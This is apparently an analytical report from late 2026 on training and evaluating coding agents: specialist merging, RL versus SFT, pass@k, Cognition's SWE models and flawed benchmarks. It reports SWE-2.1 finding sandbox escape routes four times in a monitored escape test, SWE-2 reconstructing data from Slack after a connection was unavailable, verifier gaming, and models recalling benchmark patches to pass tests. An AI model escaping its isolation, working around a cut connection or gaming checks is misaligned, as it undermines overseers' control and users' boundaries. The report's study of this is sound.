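Gao and colleagues made three corrections. They gave each instruction-following token about 48 times the weight of a token from the other two skills, so that all three skills had equal total weight. During training, they moved weight towards whichever skill was furthest from its teacher. The opposite rule, which boosts skills with a weak signal, made training collapse after 74 steps because a skill that had nearly caught up with its teacher kept gaining weight. They also recalculated the student's probabilities before every update, since the student changes several times while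 it learns from one batch.

The code in this experiment was short solutions to competition problems. Coding agents write far more in one session, so a developer who merges a coding specialist with a conversational one and counts all tokens equally will probably favour coding. IQuest-Q1's training software divides each rollout's contribution by the number of tokens the model wrote, which keeps long sessions from outweighing short tasks. Cursor had removed the same division from Composer 2's RL because it penalised long failures too little.

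### Cheaper ways to merge

Developers can also combine the specialists' weights directly, with no further training. If θ₀ stands for the weights of the shared starting model and θ₁, θ₂ and so on for those of the specialists, one common method is

θ = θ₀ + c₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + c₂(θ₂ − θ₀) + …

where each c sets how much of that specialist's change to keep. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, this recovered 71.7 percent of the specialists' gain, twice as much as plain distillation. Simple averaging of the weights recovered 32.9 percent. Kuaishou rejected averaging because it makes a model forget, but that is a weaker objection to the version with adjustable amounts. IQuest-Q1 uses both distillation and a form of weight merging.

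The older method of copying successful sessions may also work better than its recent reputation suggests. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) compared it with on-policy distillation on four models of up to 8 billion parameters. They merged two sets of specialists. The first covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries, and the second covered database queries, online shopping and household tasks in a text-based world. SFT on the specialists' successful sessions reached nearly the same accuracy as on-policy distillation, which took 14.8 times as many GPU hours of training for the first set and 23.1 times as many for the second.

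Xie and colleagues think earlier comparisons were unfair to SFT. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, separately for each method, and found that the learning rate alone could change the SFT score by up to 11.3 points. In *Open-MOPD*, SFT on successful answers had recovered only 12.6 percent of the specialists' gain. With the same data but better tuning and selection of sessions, Xie and colleagues got SFT to perform as well as on-policy distillation.

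This is a serious challenge to on-policy distillation, which many large developers have adopted, but none of the tasks involved repairing a real repository. SFT prepares a student poorly for its own mistakes, so on-policy distillation could still do better in sessions of several hundred tool calls. Some developers have chosen SFT anyway because it is cheaper, and Xie and colleagues list Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash among the models merged this way.

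### Whether programming practice helps or harms other abilities

A general model can absorb a coding specialist only if practice at programming doesn't ruin its other skills. OpenAI's figures are somewhat reassuring. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 92.6 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the general GPT-5.2 scored 92.4. The coding model did better on a test of spreadsheet models for investment banking, with 79.3 percent to 68.4, but worse on another finance test, with 54.0 to 59.5. OpenAI hasn't said exactly which model it started from, so these scores don't show whether the coding practice caused the differences.

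Du, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, ran a more controlled test. They turned programming problems into tasks that an agent solves by calling tools. In one task, the agent must find the number in a sorted list that is closest to a target, without seeing the list. One tool gives the list's length and the target, another looks up the number at a chosen position, and a third submits the answer. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The collection has 13,000 environments, and the tasks take 44 steps on average.

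After RL on these tasks, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct improved on quite different work:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service for a shop | 41.4% | 54.4% |
| Customer service for an airline | 26.8% | 31.2% |
| Household tasks in a text-based world | 66.8% | 80.8% |
| Logic puzzles | 24.2% | 29.0% |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 70.0% | 71.2% |

Du and colleagues found that the trained agents planned further ahead before acting, which would help in all of these settings. The average score across their tests rose by 7.3 points for this model but only 2.8 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Training with tools can also weaken a skill that earlier training had improved. QwQ-32B, already heavily trained in reasoning, gained 2.4 points on average but fell from 79.9 to 76.6 percent on the logic puzzles.

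The CodeGym experiment is good evidence that practice at long sequences of tool calls carries over to other tasks. It is weaker evidence about practice at repairing software, because the agents in CodeGym never write code.

*MCP-Universe RL* used one RL recipe to train gpt-oss-20b separately in three domains. The success rate rose from about 0.11 to 0.43 in bug fixing and from 0.22 to 0.52 in web research, with a smaller gain on everyday applications. A lab can evidently reuse most of its training software across domains, but nobody tested whether the bug-fixing agent had become better or worse at research.

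### Forgetting under RL and under SFT

How a model learns a new skill also affects what it forgets. *RL's Razor* (2025), by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, reports that RL preserved a model's earlier abilities better than SFT did, even when both taught the new task equally well. They attribute this to RL reinforcing the model's own attempts, so that it tends to find a way to do the new task that is close to the model's existing behaviour. SFT can pull the model towards examples it would rarely have written, and the further the model moves from its existing behaviour, the more it forgets.

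CodeGym's results fit this explanation. Du and colleagues also trained the 32-billion-parameter model with SFT, on 10,000 sessions from either of two sources:

| Training | New CodeGym tasks | Average on other work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | 42.3% |
| SFT on sessions generated by correct programs | 65.6% | 41.3% |
| SFT on a stronger model's successful sessions | 75.0% | 47.9% |
| RL | 81.0% | 49.6% |

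Only the sessions generated by programs lowered the model's average on other work, and these are presumably the least like anything the model would write. SFT on another model's sessions produced most of the benefit of RL. RL's remaining 1.7-point advantage may have nothing to do with forgetting, because RL also gave the model far more practice, about 410,000 attempts if training ran for 100 steps.

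Xie and colleagues measured the same effect when merging specialists. They describe the four methods they compared as similar in how well they preserve other abilities, but with Qwen3-8B there was a noticeable gap. These are the average changes on tests of skills that the specialists had not practised:

| Training | Mathematics, instructions and database queries | Three kinds of agent task |
|---|---|---|
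| SFT on specialists' sessions | −3.0 points | −2.0 points |
| On-policy distillation | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| Merging the weights | −1.1 | +0.7 |
| RL on all the tasks at once, without specialists | −0.4 | +2.1 |

The losses are small, even for SFT. The right-hand column is more relevant to coding agents because it shows how training on tool use affects mathematics, instruction following and knowledge. RL improved them slightly. Meta's SWE-RL had also left mathematics unharmed.

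### One general model or several specialists

RL on all the tasks at once might make specialists unnecessary, but the results are mixed. In Xie and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-8B, one model trained this way gained as much as the specialists, or slightly more, on both sets. In *Open-MOPD*, the same approach recovered only 49.3 percent of the specialists' gain. The two studies used different models, tasks and tuning, and no large lab has published such a comparison for its own models. Even if training everything together works as well, specialists let separate teams make improvements at the same time, each with its own rewards and software.

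There is now a fairly strong case for choosing a single general model. GPT-5.4 did at least as well as the last Codex model on most programming tests and much better on office work, and research on transfer gives some reason to expect that training on tool use also improves other skills. Combining skills does cause some losses, as Kuaishou concedes and the incomplete recovery in *Open-MOPD* shows, but careful training kept most of them small in these experiments.

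Specialists still make sense for a company that sells programming help at a low price, as Cursor does with Composer. Such a company can also build on a general model that someone else has already merged from specialists. Cognition made SWE-2 by specialising Kimi K3, a general model made from nine specialists.

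## Cognition's further training of models already trained for code, July to November 2026

Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.7, the model from which Cognition made SWE-1.7, had both gone through extensive RL on programming before Cognition trained them further. Both still improved, although models with that much RL might be expected to gain little from more of it. Their improvement bears on a dispute that began in 2025 over whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it more often choose solutions it could already reach.

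### The best-of-K test

An average score can't answer that question. As Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, point out, a rise from 30 to 60 percent can come about in two ways. An invented model with ten tasks shows both:

| Model | Average score | Tasks solved at least once in many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training: solves six tasks half the time, four never | 30% | 60% |
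| More reliable: solves the same six every time, four never | 60% | 60% |
| More able: solves all ten, each 60 percent of the time | 60% | 100% |

The best-of-K test, which researchers usually call pass@k, tells them apart. Each model gets K attempts at every task, and a task counts as solved if any attempt passes. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. A task that the model solves once in a hundred tries therefore has a 92 percent chance of counting as solved at K = 256. To reduce the role of luck, researchers make n attempts, where n is at least K, count the c successes, and calculate

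1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that K attempts drawn at random from the n are all failures.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to models trained by RL on mathematics, short programming problems and questions about images. With one attempt, the RL versions did better. With tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and then overtook them. One run tested Qwen2.5-7B on 821 hard mathematics problems that were not in its RL training:

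| RL steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Results for programming looked similar. The starting model solved 23 of about 50 consecutive LiveCodeBench problems at least once. A version trained by RL on 12,000 programming exercises solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

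In mathematics, the starting model also gave high probabilities to the RL model's answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. This is plausible because the policy gradient can only reinforce text that the model has already produced. By contrast, a Qwen model trained to copy the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its starting model, however many attempts both had.

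All these models answered in one go. Yue and colleagues suggest that an agent that acts, sees the result and tries again might find solutions that a model answering in one go never would.

### When the model can act on what it sees

Composer 2 is such an agent. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report*, its average and best-of-K scores rose together throughout RL. Cursor takes this as a sign that RL widened the range of problems the model could solve. The strength of this evidence depends on K, because the RL models in Yue and colleagues' tests also beat their base models when given few attempts, and fell behind only after tens or hundreds.

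Zhai and colleagues varied both the number of attempts and the number of tool calls allowed in each attempt. They used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool, then gave it 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that need two searches, such as finding a film's director and then that director's nationality. RL raised the number of questions solved at least once from 77 to 81. The model gained five questions and lost one.

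That margin is small. On 100 mathematics problems without tools, the same model gained three and lost three, which suggests how much results can change by chance. The evidence that RL did better than SFT is stronger. SFT on correct sessions for the same 200 training problems lowered the count to 73. The RL model solved nine questions that the SFT model never solved, while the reverse was true of only one.

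*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to programming. Its RL agents stayed ahead of the starting models as the number of attempts grew, including on programming tasks that allow several rounds of feedback. Better individual decisions don't explain the lead, because when both versions of Qwen3-4B faced the same point in a programming session, the RL version made the better move only 46.8 percent of the time. That rose to 67.3 percent after the researchers inserted a mistake. The RL version went on to complete 38.5 percent of these sessions, compared with 22.9 percent for the starting model. The RL agents' lead shrank when they had few turns, and on some tasks it disappeared.

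These findings suggest how both sides could be right. Suppose a session contains 20 setbacks, and the starting model recovers from each with probability 0.6. It gets through all of them about once in 27,000 attempts (0.6²⁰). If RL raises the probability to 0.9, it gets through 12 percent of the time. The starting model could already make each recovery, but someone who ran it once, or even a hundred times, would be very unlikely to see it finish the job. The evidence from short problems favours the view that RL mainly makes a model more reliable, but in long sessions greater reliability at each setback can amount to a new ability.

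### What Cognition gained on two Kimi models

Cognition released SWE-1.7 in July 2026 and SWE-2 in September. Pan and colleagues compare the first with Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code, and Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares the second with Kimi K3:

| Test | Kimi K2.7 Code | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 (Cognition's own benchmark) | 30.1% | 42.3% | 44.2% | 50.0% |
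| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7% | 81.5% | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 73.5% | 77.8% | – | – |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | – | 37.7% | 68.5% | 73.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | – | 7.6% | 21.5% | 27.3% |

Pan and colleagues say their gains challenge the idea of a "post-training ceiling", a point beyond which more RL no longer helps. The results support them, since SWE-2 cut Kimi K3's failures on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by more than a third, although the gain in score looks modest.

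These scores are averages, so they don't settle the dispute over new abilities. The model in Yue and colleagues' run averaged 28 percent after RL, while its starting model solved 69 percent of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. The trained model's average could have more than doubled without it solving any problem that the starting model never solved. Kimi K3 may have had similar room for its average to rise. Running Kimi K3 and SWE-2 a few hundred times each on the same tasks would show whether SWE-2 solves anything that Kimi K3 never does.

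The scores in the table also depend heavily on the starting model. On DeepSWE, Kimi K3 scored 30.8 points higher than SWE-1.7 before Cognition trained it, and Cognition's training then added 4.5 points. Kimi K3 also scored higher than SWE-1.7, a specialized coding model, on FrontierCode before this training.

### Why training stalls

RL learns only from differences between a model's attempts, but it tends to make those attempts more alike. This problem is called entropy collapse, where entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities. Pan and colleagues describe strong models that stop exploring, so their rewards level off within a few hundred steps. They attribute part of this to how training penalizes rare, bad tokens.

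For each possible next token, the model calculates a number x, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + exp(x₃))

Take three tokens with probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, where the third sends the session off course. If the model happens to choose the third, the policy gradient changes the three logits in proportion to

A · (−p₁, −p₂, p₁ + p₂)

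For a failed attempt with an advantage of −1, the logits change in the proportions +0.70, +0.29 and −0.99. The third token becomes less likely, as it should. But the first token's logit rises more than the second's, although the attempt tested neither. With a step size of 0.5, the new probabilities are about 0.744, 0.251 and 0.005. Most of the probability the first token gained came from the second. Real steps are far smaller, but a long training run contains a great many of them.

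Top-p sampling helps by limiting the choice to just enough of the most likely tokens to reach a set total probability, say 0.98. Here the first two tokens have a combined probability of 0.99, so the model never picks the third and training never penalizes it. Pan and colleagues say top-p sampling contributed significantly to holding off the collapse.

A filter of this kind had made Golubev and colleagues' model worse, because their training software still calculated probabilities as if every token were available. A developer who wants the filter can have the training software calculate probabilities over only the tokens the filter keeps. In this example, the first two tokens would then have probabilities of 0.707 and 0.293.

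Other remedies have drawbacks. Some developers add a fixed bonus for entropy. Applied Compute, which has trained a model with Cognition, warns that the right size for this bonus lies in a narrow range that shifts during training, so a fixed bonus usually only delays the collapse. A penalty for moving away from the starting model preserves that model's habits, good or bad, but not necessarily variety. When Yue and colleagues added such a penalty, the average score stayed about the same, but the model solved far fewer problems with 128 attempts. They also made their RL models choose tokens more randomly, to match the starting models' entropy. This helped slightly, but the starting models still solved more problems when given many attempts, so lost variety explains only part of the narrowing.

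Like Cognition, Microsoft AI (2026) got RL to run for longer. It designed the RL for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 so that the model would keep improving over many thousands of steps, with each doubling of the training adding about as much improvement as the last.

### Filtering and hardening the tasks

A long training run also needs tasks the model can still learn from. For SWE-1.7, Cognition's software ran every task to check that it worked, removed those with little learning signal, and made the rest harder to game. Removing low-signal tasks matters more when a model has already had a lot of RL, because it will solve many ordinary tasks every time.

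For SWE-2, Cognition tripled the number of environments and used earlier versions of the model to harden the verifiers, in repeated rounds. Presumably, if an earlier version passes a task it hasn't done, Cognition can find the weakness in the verifier and repair it before training continues. This method will miss any trick that the earlier versions haven't learned. Cognition also added what it calls instruction-following overlays, which are probably extra demands on existing tasks, such as a rule that the hotel repair must not add a new library.

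### A price for each level of effort

SWE-1.7 explored a project so thoroughly before editing that users complained it overthought simple tasks. SWE-2 offers several effort levels, and Cognition trained all of them in a single RL run with the reward

R = S − λₑC

S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is its cost, and λₑ is the penalty for effort level e. Moonshot had trained separate specialists for Kimi K3's effort levels and then merged them.

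Suppose four attempts at the hotel bug cost either $0.50 or $2, and λ is 0.2 per dollar at medium effort and 0.02 at maximum effort. These are invented values, and the advantages below use a plain average as the baseline, whereas Cognition weights its baseline by length:

| Attempt | Reward, medium | Advantage, medium | Reward, maximum | Advantage, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, $0.50 | 0.90 | +0.65 | 0.99 | +0.515 |
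| Success, $2 | 0.60 | +0.35 | 0.96 | +0.485 |
| Failure, $0.50 | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.01 | −0.485 |
| Failure, $2 | −0.40 | −0.65 | −0.04 | −0.515 |

The lower-cost success scores higher than the costlier one by λ times the difference in cost, which is 0.30 at medium effort and 0.03 at maximum. Training therefore strongly favours the lower-cost solution at medium effort, but hardly does so at maximum effort.

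λ also works as an exchange rate. At 0.2 per dollar, spending another dollar pays only if it raises the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points. At 0.02, two points are enough. Cognition set each λ to match the slope of Kimi K3's own curve of performance against cost at that effort level. If an extra dollar at some level bought Kimi K3 four more points, λ there would be 0.04. At the start of training, the model then gains nothing by simply spending more or less, so it has to find ways of working that give more success for the same money. With a much higher λ, it could raise its reward just by giving up sooner.

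This penalty rises linearly with cost, whereas Cursor's penalty for Composer 2 adds less for each further unit of effort. Cognition wanted training to reflect what users pay, and their bills keep rising on long jobs. But a linear penalty can make hard tasks not worth attempting. With λ at 0.2, a success that costs $5 earns a reward of 0, the same as a failure that costs nothing. Such tasks have to be left to the higher effort levels, which have smaller penalties.

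On FrontierCode 1.1, SWE-2 at medium effort scored higher than SWE-1.7 with 58 percent fewer turns and at 81 percent lower cost. In the median run, it began editing at step 18, compared with step 48 for SWE-1.7. Kimi K3's greater skill must account for part of this, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

Cognition also describes SWE-2 as more resourceful when it meets an obstacle. In one case, a connection it needed was unavailable, so it reconstructed the data from Slack messages it could already read. Cognition considers this within the user's boundaries, though a user who had cut the connection on purpose might disagree.

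### SWE-2 Flash: more reading before RL

On 4 November, Cognition released SWE-2 Flash, which started from Inkling-Small, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines. *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) describes how Cognition added "mid-training", another name for continued pretraining, to its recipe for the first time. Cognition trained Inkling-Small on a few trillion tokens of scientific articles, blogs, code and other text in three stages, with the scarcest and best material towards the end.

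Cognition chose the mixture by measuring how many tokens each candidate needed to match a baseline mixture's loss on a private set of code. If the baseline needed ten billion tokens and a candidate needed eight billion, the candidate was better. Cognition then ran RL on carefully checked tasks that were more varied than before.

| Test | Inkling-Small | SWE-2 Flash | SWE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 3.2% | 24.0% | 23.8% |
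| DeepSWE 1.1 | 17.4% | 60.1% | 73.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 64.7% | 89.2% | 92.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.9% | 20.0% | 27.3% |
| ExploitBench (exploiting security flaws) | 11.3% | 34.8% | 36.1% |

(FrontierCode 2.0 is much harder than the version in the earlier table. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives SWE-2 a score of 50.0 percent on the old version and 23.9 on the new one.)

Flash is a tenth the size of SWE-2 and a fifth the price. It improved far more over its starting model, Inkling-Small, than SWE-2 did over Kimi K3, but Inkling-Small was much weaker at programming than Kimi K3, and the table doesn't separate the effect of mid-training from that of RL.

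Even Yue and colleagues could accept gains of this size, because mid-training can enable a model to produce new solutions, which RL then makes frequent. In *HE-SNR*, a study of how to measure progress during mid-training, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) assume that models acquire their software engineering skills at this stage and that later training only draws them out. SWE-2.1 is hard to reconcile with such a strict division.

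### SWE-2.1 and the narrow specialist

SWE-2.1, released on 24 November, started from the same Kimi K3 as SWE-2, and Cognition again used only RL. The scores are those in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026). Kimi K3.1 is a newer version of Kimi K3:

| Test | SWE-2 | SWE-2.1 | Kimi K3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 24.1 | 41.3 | 19.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 24.2 | 50.0 | 59.7 |
| ProgramBench | 17.0 | 44.0 | 31.5 |
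| SWE Marathon v1.2 | 32.5 | 54.9 | 38.8 |
| ExploitBench | 36.1 | 80.0 | 74.7 |

This is Cognition's best evidence against a ceiling. Training had already improved Kimi K3 once to produce SWE-2, and a better recipe more than doubled SWE-2's score on three of these five tests. The results still don't show what Kimi K3 could have solved with hundreds of attempts, but if RL only made solutions Kimi K3 could already produce more frequent, there must have been a very large number of them.

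Cognition says much of the coding gain came from targeting general intelligence and long tasks. It widened the training tasks to include science, performance engineering and cybersecurity, with sessions lasting from a few minutes to many hours. It also found a way to control the length of attempts during training, which had fluctuated and made training unstable. On ExploitGym, where an agent has to break into software, SWE-2.1 kept finding more solutions as it worked for up to six hours, and extra time helped it much more than it helped the model it was trained from. That fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that the benefits of RL appear when an agent has enough turns.

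The gain in cybersecurity was partly deliberate, since the training included cybersecurity tasks. The gain also made the training riskier. Cognition set up a recurring test in which the model tries to escape its isolated environment, and researchers get an alert if it succeeds. Cognition had already searched the environment for weaknesses, but the model found new ones four times. Cognition released SWE-2.1 with safeguards against the most dangerous uses and offers a less restricted version for defensive work. It is withholding the weights of SWE-2 Flash from the public for now.

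A narrower project from April shows how the broad mixture of tasks may have helped. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that Cognition and Applied Compute trained by RL only to find bugs. On cases like those in its training, the model closed a 0.09 gap with Claude Opus 4.6 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed bugs and false alarms. On unfamiliar cases, training narrowed the gap only from 0.49 to 0.29. Such a model can still be useful because it is much faster and cheaper, but only for work similar to its training.

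Cognition still sells SWE-2.1 as a coding model, but it is no longer a narrow specialist like SWE-Check. Cognition attributes much of its progress in programming to broader training, and OpenAI had already merged its coding models back into general ones. Comparing SWE-2.1 with a version trained only on software repair, using the same amount of computing, would show how much the breadth helped. The lead a specialist gains from extra training can also be brief. Kimi K3, for example, outscored SWE-1.7 without any of Cognition's training. Cognition can still reuse its collection of environments and its training methods with each new starting model.

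## Which model to trust with which programming work, late 2026

Rankings of coding models change quickly, so a buyer needs a way to choose a model as well as a list of the current leaders. Buyers may mean four different things by trusting a model:

| Kind of trust | Question for the hotel's owner | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Can the model repair the bills? | Changes that reviewers accept |
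| Predictable behaviour | Will it do as well on the next similar bug? | Repeated attempts at the same tasks |
| Staying within instructions | Will it leave last month's invoices alone? | Records of its tool calls |
| Continued supply | Will the owner still be able to use it next spring? | Contracts, licences and laws |

Most published benchmarks measure only ability, averaged over many tasks. The other three kinds of trust depend more on the harness, the user's instructions and the companies involved.

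### The harness is part of the score

*Composer 2 Technical Report* lists two Terminal-Bench scores for several models, one from the model's developer and one that Cursor obtained or took from the public leaderboard:

| Model | Developer's score | Other score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 77.3% | 64.8% | −12.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.1% | 66.5% | −8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.4% | 58.0% | −7.4 |
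| GPT-5.2 | 62.2% | 60.5% | −1.7 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 59.6% | +3.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 47.3% | −3.5 |

By the developers' figures, Claude Opus 4.6 beats GLM-5 by 9.2 points. In the other column, GLM-5 leads by 1.6 points, but Claude ran in Claude Code there and GLM-5 ran in Cursor's harness. The harness doesn't explain every difference, since OpenAI's safety filters refused some tasks in Cursor's run, and the reasoning settings or time limits may also have differed. Still, a team that runs GPT-5.4 in its own harness has no good reason to expect it to score 75.1 percent.

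Changing the harness sometimes has little effect on a model's score. Cognition reports 68.5 percent for Kimi K3 on DeepSWE 1.1, and the benchmark's official leaderboard lists it at 67.3 percent with a different harness, mini-SWE-agent.

Published comparisons often mix harnesses. For the Kimi K3 launch announcement, Moonshot usually ran K3 in its own Kimi Code, the Claude models in Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, it used each rival's best score in any harness. This compares models at their best fairly, but it doesn't predict how they will do in a single product.

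Kimi K3 is unstable without its earlier reasoning, which some harnesses leave out to save space. A harness can therefore make a good model unpredictable. For the hotel bug, the model's context would then include its change from adding 30 to adding 31, but not its reasoning that this might not work for longer stays.

When a session switches from another model to K3 partway through, the conversation contains none of K3's own reasoning. Moonshot recommends a harness with verified compatibility. A team that wants K3 to take over a job should start a new session with a request that describes the state of the work.

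### Different benchmarks, different winners

Cognition published scores for its own SWE-2.1 and several rivals in November. Muse Wonder is Meta's model, and Gemini 4 Neon is Google's. The table doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | ProgramBench | SWE-Atlas QA | SWE Marathon 1.2 |
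|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.3 | 65.8 | 65.0 | 77.4 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 46.2 | 65.2 | 45.0 | 71.8 | 58.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 43.8 | 61.5 | 66.0 | 61.3 | 68.8 |
| SWE-2.1 | 41.3 | 50.0 | 44.0 | 71.0 | 54.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.9 | 38.8 | 21.5 | 73.4 | 7.9 |
| Muse Wonder | 25.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 73.4 | 30.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 | 19.9 | 59.7 | 31.5 | 70.2 | 38.8 |

Claude Opus 5.5 is the safest choice on these figures, since it leads four of the five tests and trails GPT-6.2 Sol by one point on the fifth, ProgramBench. The other models' rankings change more from test to test. GPT-6.2 Sol comes last on SWE-Atlas QA, while Grok 4.7 ties for second there but comes last on SWE Marathon. SWE-2.1 scores more than twice as high as Kimi K3.1 on FrontierCode 2.0, but 9.7 points lower on Terminal-Bench 4.1.

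Some of the gaps between models are too small to matter. Cognition gave Opus 5.5 a score of 45.5 on FrontierCode 2.0 in October and 47.3 in November. Since one company's published scores for the same model can differ by 1.8 points, Opus's 1.1-point lead over Gemini 4 Neon is weak evidence that it is the better model.

SWE-2.1 and Kimi K3.1 swap places between Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0, which differ in how fully their requests specify the work. Cognition's account of FrontierCode 2.0 quotes a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent must build a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. The request lists the functions to include and the features to leave out, describes the hidden tests, and requires a program at least 5,000 times as fast. FrontierCode's requests are less complete, so the agent has to work out from the existing code what else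 the maintainers would want. Terminal-Bench is therefore more relevant to teams that write careful specifications, and FrontierCode to teams that write one-line requests.

### How FrontierCode grades a change

FrontierCode is meant to measure whether a maintainer could merge the agent's work. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks, using repositories they maintain, and each spent over 40 hours per task. They corrected or improved the original human solution in 80 percent of the tasks, so a merged pull request is often an imperfect reference solution.

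Each task has a list of criteria with different weights. Some are "blocking", meaning that a solution that fails any one of them scores 0. For a hotel task, the blocking criteria might be that two-month stays produce the right bill and that older bookings still load. A clear, well-tested patch that prevented older bookings from loading would then score 0.

The final score is therefore not the share of patches a maintainer would merge. If solutions that pass the blocking criteria earn 80 percent of the marks on average, a score of 47.3 means about 59 percent of solutions passed (0.473 / 0.8).

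Version 2.0 puts more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, a request may mention a bug in one part of the code when a similar part has the same bug. If the hotel's refunds use the same faulty subtraction as its bills, a thorough agent repairs both. This is close to overstepping, and some owners would rather hear about the refunds than find them changed. FrontierCode also grades how well an agent judges the scope of a task, but its criteria reflect the preferences of open-source maintainers, which may differ from a particular team's.

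Cognition owns the benchmark and sells one of the models on it. It ranks three rivals above SWE-2.1, so it isn't simply arranging a win. But a company can also favour its own model by choosing training methods according to the score, as Cursor could with CursorBench. The change of version gives some reason to suspect this. Of the eight models that Cognition tested on both versions, SWE-2 came third on FrontierCode 1.1 and sixth on 2.0:

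| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | Change in points | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | −9.1 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | −10.5 | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | −26.1 | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | −19.0 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | −21.2 | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder | 47.0% | −22.7 | 24.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | −26.5 | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | −24.6 | 19.3% |

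SWE-2 may have suited the older tasks unusually well, or the harder tasks may have exposed the limits of Kimi K3, the model it was built on, whose score fell by almost the same amount. SWE-2.1 came out four weeks after the new version and scored far higher on it, but gained even more on Terminal-Bench 4.1. Although Cognition's training clearly improved the model overall, FrontierCode may still overstate SWE-2.1's lead over Kimi K3.1.

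### Why OpenAI gave up on two public benchmarks

FrontierCode uses expensive grading to address problems with benchmarks that take their tests straight from old pull requests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the best known of these benchmarks, in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

The first is that many tests reject correct work. From the 500 tasks, OpenAI selected 138 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138, or about 82 tasks. In one, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the description. In another, the tests check for all three bug fixes from the original pull request, but the description mentions only one of the bugs. A model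 that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, which left almost no room for honest improvement.

The second reason is that models had seen the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models over 15 turns about what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced a human patch from a fragment of its description, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote out a patch when given only the task's ID. Remembering such details can help a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the description didn't require but that was introduced in a later release of the software.

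The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI might also have a strategic interest in retiring the benchmark, since contamination can inflate its rivals' scores. That is possible, but OpenAI also published evidence against its own model, and anyone can check the faulty tests.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew that advice. It estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that software agents and a researcher judged 27.4 percent of the tasks broken, while human reviewers judged 34.1 percent broken.

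The best models' scores on this benchmark had meanwhile risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3 percent, at least a tenth of all tasks are both broken and passed. The model may have passed some of these with incomplete fixes that weak tests didn't catch, and others through lucky guesses or by recalling the original patch. Small differences in score, like the 0.8 points by which GPT-5.2-Codex beat GPT-5.2, are poor grounds for choosing a model.

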